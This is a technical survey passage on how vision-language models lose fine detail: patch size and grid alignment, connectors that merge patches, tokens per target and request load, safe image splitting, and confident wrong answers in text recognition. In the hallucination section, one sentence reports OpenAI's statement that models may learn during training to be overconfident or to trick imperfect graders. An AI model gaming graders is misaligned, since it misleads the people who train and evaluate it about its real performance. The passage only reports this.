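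Other results from the same experiments help separate the two. The table rearranges the accuracies for DeiT-Base, a standard vision transformer, by number of tokens. Each step down quadruples the number of tokens and each step to the right quadruples the number of pixels, while the other count stays the same.

| Tokens | 64 × 64 image | 128 × 128 image |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.2% | not tested |
| 64 | 76.9% | 78.1% |
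| 256 | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,024 | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 4,096 | 81.3% | 82.9% |

Going from 16 to 256 tokens raised accuracy on the smaller images by 11.9 points, although the pixels were the same and 16 tokens could already hold all of them. Quadrupling the pixels raised it by only 0.9 to 1.6 points, so most of the early gain probably came from dividing the image into pieces that the model could use more easily. Beyond 256 tokens, quadrupling the pixels added about 1.5 points, more than the 0.5 to 1.3 points from quadrupling the tokens.

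Adventurer gained more from extra tokens than from the extra detail in larger images. With 224-pixel images, changing from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches added 1.3 points. Switching to 448-pixel images with 16-pixel patches, which produces the same number of tokens, added another 0.4. The original ImageNet photos average about 490 by 430 pixels, so the larger images did contain extra detail.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) held the number of tokens fixed while enlarging images and patches together. It reports that a base-size model's accuracy was 64.4% with 32-pixel patches on 224-pixel images and 64.7% with 64-pixel patches on 448-pixel images. This fits the view that the number of tokens matters most, but the evidence is weak because much of the added detail may never have got past the patch embedding. A 64-pixel patch has 12,288 colour values, and a matrix multiplication can't keep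 them all in a token of 768 numbers.

Extra computation alone doesn't fully explain the benefit of smaller patches. Wang and colleagues also tried making their models larger instead of making the patches smaller. For standard transformers, the two methods at first gave similar accuracy for the same computation. For Adventurer, adding parameters stopped helping at about 760 million, while smaller patches continued to help.

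Smaller patches require much more computation and may not help in every setting. *Navigating Scaling Laws* (2023) found that 6-pixel patches brought some further gains but required an extremely large amount of computation, and that 4-pixel patches did worse. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026), reducing the patches from 28 pixels to 1 improved the classification of medical images 28 pixels wide, but raised the computation per image from 0.04 to 16.71 billion operations.

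Smaller patches also helped with tasks that depend on exact outlines, which matters because classifying the main subject of a photo is a poor test of fine detail. When Wang and colleagues had Adventurer label every part of a scene, its score for overlap with the true regions rose from 44.0 with 16-pixel patches to 46.8 with 2-pixel patches.

### When an edge falls between two patches

The position of the cuts can matter as well as their spacing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grid2Matrix* with 512-pixel-wide images of a grid of coloured squares. The task is to give the colour of every square as a number, in the right order. To see what the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B keep, they froze the encoders and trained probes on their features, taken before the connector merges them. Both encoders divide the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches.

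When the grid also had 32 by 32 cells, so that each cell filled one patch, the probes identified every cell correctly, but the complete models failed on much smaller grids. The table gives the probes' accuracy with three colours, where guessing would score 33%.

| Grid | Cells per patch side | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 1.5 | 98.8% | 72.3% |
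| 64 × 64 | 2 | 69.3% | 54.8% |

As the cells become smaller, accuracy peaks at 32 and 48 cells per side and is lower for nearby grid sizes whose cells line up less regularly with the patches. Zhang and colleagues found that the probes did best on cells strictly inside a patch, worse on cells that touched a patch border, and worst on cells that a border cut in two.

This explains why the probes did worse at 64 cells per side than at 62 or 65, even though the grid lines up perfectly with the patches at 64. In the aligned grid, all four cells in a patch touch its border. In the slightly misaligned grids, borders cut some cells in two, but other cells lie strictly inside a patch and raise the average.

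Some of the loss may come from blending in the probe rather than from the encoder. Before classifying the cells, the probe interpolates the 32 by 32 feature map to the size of the grid. A 32 by 32 grid needs no interpolation, but in a 33 by 33 grid most cells receive a blend of several patches.

Qwen's result at 64 cells per side is also weaker than it looks, because a reader who knew only the most common colour in each patch, and gave that answer for all four cells, would do better than its probe. With three equally likely colours, this reader would be right 59% of the time. InternVL's probe was right more often than that, so its features must contain some information about how colours are arranged within a patch.

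Four cells with three possible colours have only 81 arrangements, so a lack of room is not the problem here. Training again makes a large difference. The probe identified only 75% of the cells in a 32 by 32 grid when it used the original SigLIP2 encoder, but all of them when it used the encoder after its training as part of Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from training on charts, tables and documents, and from a change the developers made to how the encoder represents position.

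A second grid experiment appears to show the opposite. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured cells, usually 6 by 6, and asked how many cells it had per side. As they varied the cell width, accuracy dropped sharply at regular intervals, when the edges of the cells lined up with the edges of the patches. In Qwen3-VL, whose patches are 16 pixels wide, the drops came at cell widths of 48, 64 and 80 pixels. In Qwen2.5-VL, with 14-pixel patches, they came near multiples of 14.

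| | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | identify the colour of every cell | count the cells along one side |
| What gives the answer | a probe on the encoder's features | the whole vision-language model |
| Cells in the cases above | at most one patch wide | at least three patches wide |
| When cells line up with patches | usually better | worse |

Hu and colleagues attribute the drops to what individual patches contain. When a cell is exactly three patches wide, every patch lies inside one cell and has a single colour. No patch contains an edge, so in their view cutting the image into patches erases the evidence the model needs for counting. When the cells don't line up with the patches, many patches contain two colours and therefore show an edge directly.

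Comparing neighbouring patches can still reveal the edges. If a red patch lies next to a blue one, there must be an edge between them. Two neighbouring cells can have the same colour by chance, which hides the edge at that point. But a whole line of a 6 by 6 grid is hidden only if all six pairs of cells along it match, and with eight colours the chance of that is 1 in 262,144. The patch colours and positions are therefore almost always enough to count the cells.

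Encoders can also retain relations between patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes probes that predict from the features of two patches whether both belong to the same object. A probe on DINOv2, another image encoder, could tell two overlapping deer apart.

The miscounting therefore looks more like a failure to use information than a loss of it. The probes in Grid2Matrix support this for Qwen3-VL, since they recovered the colour of every patch-sized cell from the encoder's output. The comparison is limited because Hu and colleagues tested a different size of the model, and counting is a different task from naming colours.

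Merging doesn't seem to explain the drops in accuracy. Qwen3-VL's visual tokens are 32 pixels wide, so the edges of 64-pixel cells all fall between tokens. But accuracy also dropped with 48-pixel cells, where three of the five inner edges run through the middle of a token. One plausible explanation is that the encoder represents an edge clearly only when the edge passes through a patch, and that the language model doesn't infer the other edges from the colours.

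Even a slight blur might let the model detect the edges. Recent Qwen models round each side of an image to a multiple of 32 pixels, which is why the 4000 by 3000 photo became 4000 by 3008. If the same rule applied in this experiment, a grid of six 50-pixel cells would shrink from 300 pixels to 288, making each cell 48 pixels wide. The cell edges would also fall between patches, but shrinking would have mixed a little of each colour into the neighbouring patch.

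### How connectors merge patches

The table compares three connectors, using the sizes that Li and colleagues list in *Lost in Embeddings*.

| Model | Features from the encoder | Visual tokens | Numbers before | Numbers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 589,824 | 2,359,296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,280 | 516,096 |
| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 663,552 | 262,144 |

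LLaVA's connector processes each patch separately and outputs a longer list of numbers than it receives, so it has ample room to keep all of the patch's features. Qwen2.5-VL's connector joins the features of four neighbouring patches into a list of 5,120 numbers and reduces it to 3,584. This reduction can't preserve every possible set of features, although each resulting token still has room for all the pixel values in the four patches.

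Idefics2 compresses the image further. Its connector has 64 learned queries that gather information from the patches by attention. The resulting tokens contain fewer numbers than the 338,688 colour values in 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. They could still hold all the pixel data, because they have room for 4.2 million bits at 16 bits per number, and the pixels take up 2.7 million at 8 bits per value. But the connector would have to pack the pixels very efficiently, and ordinary training does little to encourage this.

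The method of merging also affects what information is kept. If a connector averaged four patches, the result would be the same whatever their order. The token could show that the block contained one red patch and three white ones, but not which patch was red, unless the features also recorded position. Qwen2.5-VL joins the four lists end to end, which keeps their order available to the next layer. According to *RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026), learned queries like those of Idefics2 weaken the link between each token and a particular place in the image.

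Li and colleagues measured what the three connectors do in practice. Their first measure asks whether images that have similar features before the connector still have similar ones after it. For each image $x$, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours among all the images before and after, and calculate the share that appears in both lists:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}.$$

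With $k$ set to 10, 50 or 100, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL, it was slightly above 10%.

A low overlap doesn't prove that information is gone, and Li and colleagues note that a changed geometry is not loss in the strict sense. Suppose three points are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first point's nearest neighbour is the second. If a connector multiplied every first coordinate by 10, the nearest neighbour would become the third point, but dividing those coordinates by 10 would restore the original points exactly.

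Li and colleagues measured how often the five photos nearest to a bird photo included at least one of the same species. After the connector, this rate fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, even though that model had the lowest overlap. Its connector can't have added information about the birds, so it must have made existing information easier to find by distance.

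Their second measure comes closer to testing for loss. They trained a network to predict the encoder's original features from the visual tokens and calculated the squared error for each patch. On a standard set of photos, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

The order only partly matches the amount of merging, since Idefics2 merges more than Qwen2.5-VL but had a lower error. The numbers are also hard to compare between models because Li and colleagues used a simple network for LLaVA and large transformers for the other two. When they tried a transformer on the same LLaVA tokens, the error on one set of photos was 0.237 instead of 0.050.

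Qwen2.5-VL's poor score may reflect the prediction network more than the connector. Li and colleagues rescaled the features by their mean and standard deviation. If the reported errors are averages per number, a network that ignored the tokens and always predicted the mean would score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's score was no better, yet the model can read documents and describe photos from those tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the errors come from the connector or from the network they trained to reverse it.

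The measure is more informative within a single model, because the prediction network stays the same. Li and colleagues used photos taken by blind people, with questions and a record of which part of each photo contained the answer. LLaVA tended to be correct less often when the error was high in that part, but not when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 tended to answer worse wherever in the photo the error was high, and Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy had no clear relation to the error.

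In one photo, LLaVA read the fifth number as "18" when it was 8, and some of the patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest error. This is consistent with the connector losing detail, but small or unclear text could also have caused both the high error and the wrong answer. The correlation between a whole image's error and the quality of its caption was also weak, at about −0.08 for LLaVA and −0.21 for Idefics2.

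Khosla and colleagues give more direct evidence that merging affects what a model can do. They trained two models with the same architecture, data and method, but changed how patches were merged. One model pooled patches in the usual fixed blocks, and the other grouped neighbouring patches of similar colour. The second model used 21.5% fewer tokens on average and scored 0.9 points higher at counting and 1.9 points higher at estimating depth.

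The second model did worse on tasks that often depend on tiny text or symbols, losing 4.9 points on questions about infographics and 3.3 points on finding items in detailed screenshots. Khosla and colleagues examined the failures and found that the grouping sometimes absorbed very fine details into the larger areas around them. Their method first shrinks the image to at most 768 pixels on its longer side, then merges any region of fewer than 32 pixels into a neighbour. A thin letter 5 pixels tall in the shrunken image covers fewer than 32 pixels, so the method can group it with the background even when the encoder has received the letter at a higher resolution.

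## How many tokens a small object needs, and why counts fail

Small objects are worth measuring in tokens as well as pixels, because the language model receives a picture only as visual tokens. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) use an object's size in tokens and the amount of work in one request to explain why models overlook things. They sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models. In a typical request, the model received an image and a picture of one target, such as a symbol from the legend of an architect's drawing, and had to list the position of every copy in the image.

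### Tokens per target

Tokens per target, written $S$, is the number of visual tokens an object spans along one side:

$$S=\frac{ms}{t}.$$

Here $m$ is the object's size in the source image, measured as the side of a square with the same area, so an object $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high has $m=\sqrt{wh}$. The scale $s$ is the side length of the seen image divided by that of the source image, both in pixels, and $t$ is the width of a token in pixels. The car in the drone photo, about a fifth of a token wide in Claude, has an $S$ of 0.2.

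One of the drawings measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, or 86.5 million pixels, and its target symbols are 74 pixels wide. Suppose a service allows 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, which cover 2.56 million pixels. It has to reduce the drawing's pixel count by a factor of 34, which shrinks each side by a factor of 5.8. Each symbol ends up 12.7 pixels wide, so $S = 12.7/32 = 0.40$.

How many tokens would it take to show the whole drawing at $S = 1.5$? About 15,800 squares the size of one symbol would cover the sheet, and each square needs $S \times S$ tokens. For a sheet $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the minimum is therefore

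$$\frac{WH}{m^2}\,S^2=\frac{11{,}236\times 7{,}698}{74^2}\times 1.5^2\approx 35{,}500.$$

Shi and colleagues put the figure at about 35,000 tokens, 14 times the service's limit. Doubling $S$ doubles the tokens along each side of every square, so the total quadruples, to about 142,000 at $S = 3$. For the same reason, doubling a service's token limit raises the largest possible $S$ by only 41%.

The formula counts tokens but doesn't measure detail. At $S = 1.5$, the drawing is still smaller than the original, with symbols 48 pixels wide instead of 74. The car in the drone photo would span only 0.71 of Claude's tokens even at full size, so reaching 1.5 would mean enlarging the photo, which adds tokens but no new detail.

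### How recall changes with size

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of size by placing eight copies of a target symbol and eight look-alikes on a white canvas 1,024 pixels wide. The targets ranged from 8 to 64 pixels. A target counted as found if the model gave a point within half a target's width of its centre. Recall is the share of targets found.

Recall rose gradually with $S$, with no sharp threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash found half the targets at $S = 1.28$, Qwen3-VL at 0.54, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.35, Gemma 4 at 0.31 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 0.28. The estimates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are below 0.25, but they are extrapolated past the smallest targets tested. Most of these models can thus find a symbol much narrower than a token.

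Gemini 2.5's high figure is partly due to poor pointing. When Shi and colleagues asked it for the position of a single black dot, it missed by 24 to 203 pixels, whereas newer models came within about 1 pixel, so it may have seen some symbols that the test counted as missed.

Smaller targets also have fewer pixels, so this experiment alone can't show that tokens matter. Gemini 3.8 allows a better test because a developer can change the number of tokens used for the same image. The table gives its recall for targets 8 pixels wide, with $S$ calculated from the token counts.

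| Tokens per image | $S$ | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| about 257 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| about 1,090 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| about 2,210 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Vohra and Xu estimate that Gemini 3.8 Flash, even at its lowest setting, does not shrink images up to about 1,300 pixels wide. If so, the model processed the same image in all three cases, and the extra recall came from the tokens. $S$ explains most of the increase, although a statistical model that also adjusts for each setting separately fits slightly better.

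Extra tokens help most when objects have few to begin with. On floor plans, moving Gemini 3.8 from the low to the default setting raised F1 by 0.17 for items with $S$ below 1.5 and by 0.05 for the rest. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of reported points that are correct.) Moving from the default to the highest setting brought no significant gain.

$S$ is less reliable for comparing different models. Gemini's tokens cover larger squares than Claude's on large images, so an object with the same $S$ in both models would have more than twice as many pixels per side in Gemini.

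### When one request contains too much

The second quantity, the load $L$, is everything one request asks a model to search and report. Shi and colleagues tested it by keeping the symbols at 40 pixels and the canvas at 1,024 while raising the number of targets from 2 to 96, with an equal number of look-alikes.

| Model | $S$ | Recall, 2 targets | Recall, 96 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
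| GPT-5.6 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The models stopped listing symbols too early, placed points less precisely and reported look-alikes. Shrinking can't explain the extra misses, because every symbol kept its size in pixels and tokens. The models didn't run out of room to answer either, since 335 of the 336 calls in the experiment ended normally.

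Part of the load is the information that a complete answer must contain. For $n$ targets scattered at random over an area $A$, with each point allowed to be off by $\tau$ pixels, this is roughly

$$L_{\text{bit}}=n\log_2\frac{A}{n\pi\tau^2}.$$

In the experiment above, $\tau$ is 20 pixels, so a complete answer needs about 17 bits for 2 targets and 300 bits for 96. The formula doesn't include the work of searching or rejecting look-alikes.

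Searching can be the larger part of the load. Shi and colleagues cut 14 large drawings into tiles and packed several tiles into one image, keeping the number of tokens per symbol the same. GPT-5.6's recall fell from 0.77 with one tile per call to 0.74 with two, 0.68 with four and 0.47 with eight. Calls with eight tiles contained a median of only 4 targets, yet the same model had found 99% of 96 targets on the clean canvas. The number of targets is therefore a poor guide to load, and a limit measured on simple images may be far too high for a real drawing.

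Adding up to 640 grey line segments per million pixels barely changed any model's recall, so not all clutter has this effect. Increasing the canvas area eightfold at the same $S$ lowered GPT-5.6's recall for 16 targets from 1.00 to 0.91. Plain lines may be easy to ignore because they don't resemble the target, whereas real drawings contain many symbols that do.

### Finding every object and still miscounting

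A model can also find every object and then state the wrong total. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes a scene with 173 shapes of five kinds. GPT-6.1 listed 173 positions, each matching a different shape of the right kind, but its counts in the same response added up to 188. Across 50 such scenes, GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list 20 times and stated wrong counts in 19 of those responses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists and stated wrong counts in all 39 responses.

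In these responses the model had clearly received and used the details it needed, since it could give the position of every shape. Counting the list entries in code, instead of trusting the stated totals, reduced the error by 71% to 84%. Asking for the list first and then counting it in code reduced the error by 85% for GPT-6.1 and 99% for Sonnet. This helped little on aerial photos and document pages, because the lists missed objects.

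Every shape in the 50 scenes spanned less than 1.5 tokens, so $S = 1.5$ is a cautious target for planning. Objects that span fewer tokens can still be visible.

*HoloCount* (2026), a counting benchmark, reports that models systematically undercount crowded scenes and suggests that their vision encoders can't separate the objects. But it also reports that letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points. Reasoning adds nothing to the visual tokens, so much of the information needed for those extra correct answers was probably already in them. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, likewise recovered correct counts from an encoder's output when the model gave wrong ones.

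### Telling the two causes apart

When the list itself is incomplete, a developer can look for the cause by changing $S$ or $L$ and keeping the other fixed:

- To test load, cut out part of the image and send it at the same scale. The objects keep the same number of tokens, but the model has less to search. For Gemini, which fits every image to a similar number of tokens, the crop needs a blank border to keep the scale unchanged.
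- To test tokens per target, send the same region with more tokens and nothing else added.

Ordinary zooming changes both at once, so if the answer improves, we can't tell which change helped. Image quality and the object's location can matter too. *Exploring Perceptual Limitations of Multimodal LLMs on Small Visual Objects* tests text reading and varies these two factors separately from size and distractors.

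Shi and colleagues ran both tests on 12 images, each 2,048 pixels wide with 48 targets and 48 look-alikes. They also compared enlarged crops of the original with crops of the same size from a copy first shrunk fourfold. The table shows how much each change raised recall. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval lies above zero.

| Model | Less content, same $S$ | Double $S$, same content | Original pixels instead of a shrunken copy |
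|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | +0.39* | +0.03 | +0.28* |
| GPT-6.1 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.38* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.17 | −0.03 | +0.49* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.26 | 0.00 | +0.39* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.28* | +0.20* | +0.40* |
| Gemma 4 | +0.10* | +0.32* | +0.19* |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.00 | +0.46* | +0.58* |

GPT-5.6 and Qwen3-VL missed targets for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-5.6 found many more when it searched smaller crops, but hardly any more when those crops were enlarged to give them extra tokens. Qwen3-VL gained nothing from smaller crops but a great deal from enlarging them. However, the whole image would need 4,096 tokens at full size and Qwen3-VL's limit was 2,500, so doubling the scale both added tokens and restored pixels that shrinking had removed.

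The last column of the table shows that pixel detail still matters when $S$ and the content stay the same. A crop from the shrunken copy had as many tokens per target, but every model found fewer targets in it.

### What newer models change

Newer models generally need fewer tokens per target, and some can handle much larger loads. In the table below, the required $S$ is the smallest value at and above which recall and precision both stayed at 0.9 or higher on simple test images. The last two columns come from a separate test at $S = 1.5$.

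| Model | Required $S$ | Largest number of targets tested | Recall at that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 324 | 0.29 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 324 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 196 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 42 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 42 | 0.99 |

Gemini 4 receives about as many tokens per image as Gemini 3.8, so its lower required $S$ comes from using them better. The number of tokens needed grows with the square of $S$, so showing the 11,236-pixel drawing at the required $S$ takes at least 9,100 tokens for Gemini 3.8 and 1,300 for Gemini 4. The difference between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 is less certain because the intervals around their required $S$ values overlap.

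When an image contains too many targets, a model can return an empty list. With 196 targets, Opus 5.5 found every target in 10 of the 12 images and returned an empty list for the other two. With 324 targets, GPT-5.6 returned an empty list for half the images. Reasoning seems to help. GPT-5.6 found 34% of 256 targets without reasoning, and 92% of about as many at its default reasoning setting in a slightly different version of the test.

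Results on simple images are too optimistic for real drawings. For 32 of 34 architectural drawings, sending Gemini 4 the whole image already provided the $S$ that was enough in the simple test. The model's average recall across all 34 was still only 0.85, and splitting the drawings raised it to 0.98.

A call has a fixed number of tokens but a source image can be arbitrarily large, so even with better models, some images will be too big to show in one call, whatever $S$ the model needs. An agent that chooses its own crops needs a similar minimum number of tokens if it has to search the whole image.

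### When splitting an image is safe

Splitting a large image into several views gives each part its own supply of tokens. Shi and colleagues prove that this can't lower the expected number of targets found if two conditions hold. No view may show objects at a smaller scale than the whole-image call did, and neighbouring views must overlap by at least one target. The proof also needs two assumptions about how the model behaves on average:

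- Showing the same region with more tokens per target doesn't reduce the number of targets found.
- Showing only part of an image, at the same scale, doesn't reduce the number found in that part.

If we cut one view out of the whole image without changing its scale, the model should find at least as many of that view's targets as it did in the whole image, by the assumption about content. Enlarging the view to its final scale can't lower that number, by the assumption about tokens. The views overlap so that every target lies completely inside at least one of them, so adding up the results gives at least as many targets as the whole-image call.

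For the 11,236-pixel drawing, a split that meets these conditions at $S = 1.5$ uses 20 views and about 49,000 tokens. Any such split needs at least about 37,000 tokens, slightly more than the earlier 35,500 because the views must overlap.

Common ways of splitting images break these conditions. Dividing an image into quarters without overlap cut through 9% to 19% of the targets in the drawings and floor plans. Another method rescales each image so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles. On a small drawing with large symbols, this reduced $S$ from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

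The assumptions can also fail. Shi and colleagues checked 89 comparisons from their other experiments and found four clear violations, all with OpenAI models that received larger images than in the standard tests. When GPT-5.6 received full drawings at their original resolution instead of 1,600 pixels wide, its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.33, even with reasoning on. It often reported about the right number of symbols but in the wrong places, so checking only the count could have missed the failure. Before using a new high-resolution setting, a developer should therefore test a few regions at different token counts to check that more tokens don't make the results worse.

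When the conditions held, splitting significantly raised recall in 5 of 10 combinations of model and data, using 3.1 to 8.6 times as many input tokens. Gemini 3.8 gained the most, with recall rising from 0.62 to 0.90 on architectural drawings. GPT-6.1 found 63% of the targets on large floor plans without splitting and 61% with it, but 49 of the 60 plans already fitted in a single view at $S = 1.5$. Smaller views at the same scale would reduce the load further.

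The guarantee covers finding objects but not counting them. The same symbol can appear in two overlapping views, so adding the counts from each view can give too high a total even when every position is correct. Software can merge detections that lie close together, but it may also merge two separate symbols that are side by side.

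## Confident answers about details that never arrived

A confident wrong answer is one that a model gives with high stated confidence and no warning that it can't tell. If the detail is missing from the image the model receives, the answer has to come from something else, which can be the statistics of language, the rest of the scene, the wording of the question or the list of possible answers. Training can also make a model more likely to answer than to report that it can't tell.

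### Where the invented content comes from

The influence of language is easiest to see in text recognition, because researchers can print unexpected words. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes document images, read the printed string "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". On meaningless text, where language patterns don't help, its precision was 61% to 64% at the highest of three resolutions and 23% to 27% at the lowest.

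*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) compares accuracy on coherent and scrambled text, and the gap widens as the visual signal gets weaker. This suggests that the model relies more on language when the image provides less information. But scrambled text is also unlike the text in a model's training data, so the gap doesn't measure only reliance on language.

Older text-recognition software is much less prone to this. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) printed Ancient Greek and Arabic text with some characters rearranged, then scored each system against the altered text. The heaviest changes raised the character error rate, roughly the share of characters that need correcting, by 11 to 42 percentage points for five vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for two traditional recognisers. Changing only the word order made little difference to any system.

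The printed characters were clearly visible in this experiment, so language can override a visual detail even when the detail reaches the model. But not every fluent mistake comes from language. Karamolegkou and colleagues also compared the probability of each token with and without the image. In olmOCR-2-7B, the image contributed less to errors that replaced a whole Greek word than to errors that confused similar characters, while in Qwen3-VL-8B it contributed more.

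In a photo, the surroundings can help a model guess a missing detail, much as spelling can help it guess an unreadable letter. For example, a fire station makes a red truck more likely. The question can also provide clues. "What colour is the truck?" implies that there is a truck, and limiting the answers to red, purple and pink makes the colour easier to guess.

Scoring can then make guessing worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I can't tell" earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so it is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

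$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times*, from Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI researchers blame many invented answers on scoring that has no such penalty. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI adds that models may learn during training to be overconfident or to trick imperfect graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

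### Unreadable codes and lost objects

The codes in Vohra and Xu's eye exam are random, so a model has almost nothing to guess from. When the text was less than half the readable size, no model read a single code correctly. Vohra and Xu counted an answer on these images as confident if the model called the code readable or stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100. Five of the seven models met this definition in 0% to 14% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol met it in 98%, always by calling the code unreadable and stating high confidence in that answer.

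Real photos contain much more to guess from. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, and added an option stating that the image doesn't show enough detail to tell. They treated a detail as lost if the model answered wrongly from the full photo but correctly from enlarged tiles of it. The table shows what Claude and Gemini answered from the full photo in those cases.

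| Model | Could not tell | Wrong, confidence below 70 | Wrong, confidence 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

Vohra and Xu believe that the question format explains much of the difference between Gemini's results on the codes and on the photos, because a model can always make a plausible guess on a multiple-choice question but must read a code exactly. Their explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by asking the same questions without options. It also can't explain why Gemini was so much more confident than Claude, since both received the same questions and options.

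Some of these details were present in the image the model received. Claude received 304 of the 601 photos at full size, and tiles raised its accuracy on those too. Chance also plays a part, because each model got between 8 and 37 questions right from the full photo but wrong from the tiles.

The definition also leaves out lucky guesses, since it requires a wrong answer from the full photo. If a quarter of guesses are right, Flash made about 14 lucky guesses in addition to its 43 confident wrong answers in every 100 cases. Including them would lower the share of "could not tell" answers from 57% to 50%.

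Stated confidence is a rough measure. The model writes this number as part of its answer, and a 70 from Claude may not mean the same as a 70 from Gemini. The Sonnet and Sol results show that the number can even refer to a different judgement from the one the researcher intended.

The probability that a model assigns to its answer avoids that ambiguity but can be just as misleading. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows six examples in which the evidence was visible in the image, but Qwen3-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 all answered wrongly with a probability above 0.99. High confidence therefore doesn't show whether a detail reached the model.

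### Invented text in damaged documents

In a damaged document, some characters are unreadable but easy to guess from the ones around them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the KIE-HVQA benchmark in *Seeing is Believing?* to test what models do with such characters. It has 400 test items on documents such as identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, with parts of the text artificially blurred or covered.

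A model should transcribe every character that a person could recognise, including blurred ones, and leave a blank for each character that nobody could read. For example, if the "t" and the "i" in "Beautiful" are completely covered, the correct transcription has two blanks, even though a reader could guess the word.

He and colleagues compare each output with the correct one by the number of single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

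$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

The table gives average scores out of 100. The last row is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they trained for this task.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
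| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.6 | 32.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Trained model | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

He and colleagues describe their model's 28-point lead over GPT-4o on KIE-HVQA as an improvement in accuracy free of invented text. But GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which is odd for a model that reads ordinary documents well. On three standard text-reading tests, it scored 180, 167 and 163, compared with 180, 179 and 183 for their model. Its low KIE-HVQA score may therefore partly reflect trouble sorting characters into the required categories. The benchmark doesn't directly measure how often a model invents text.

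*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models and 4 traditional recognisers on documents with real damage, using 175 pages from a microfilm archive of more than 3 million. Government agencies produced most of the archive during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best error rates looked excellent. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning had a median character error rate of 1.7%, compared with 5.7% for DocTR, the best traditional system.

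The mean, however, was 11.2% for Qwen and 10.2% for DocTR. Qwen transcribed most pages almost perfectly but failed badly on a few. Gardella and colleagues found that some models skipped large parts of a page, while others got stuck repeating the same text.

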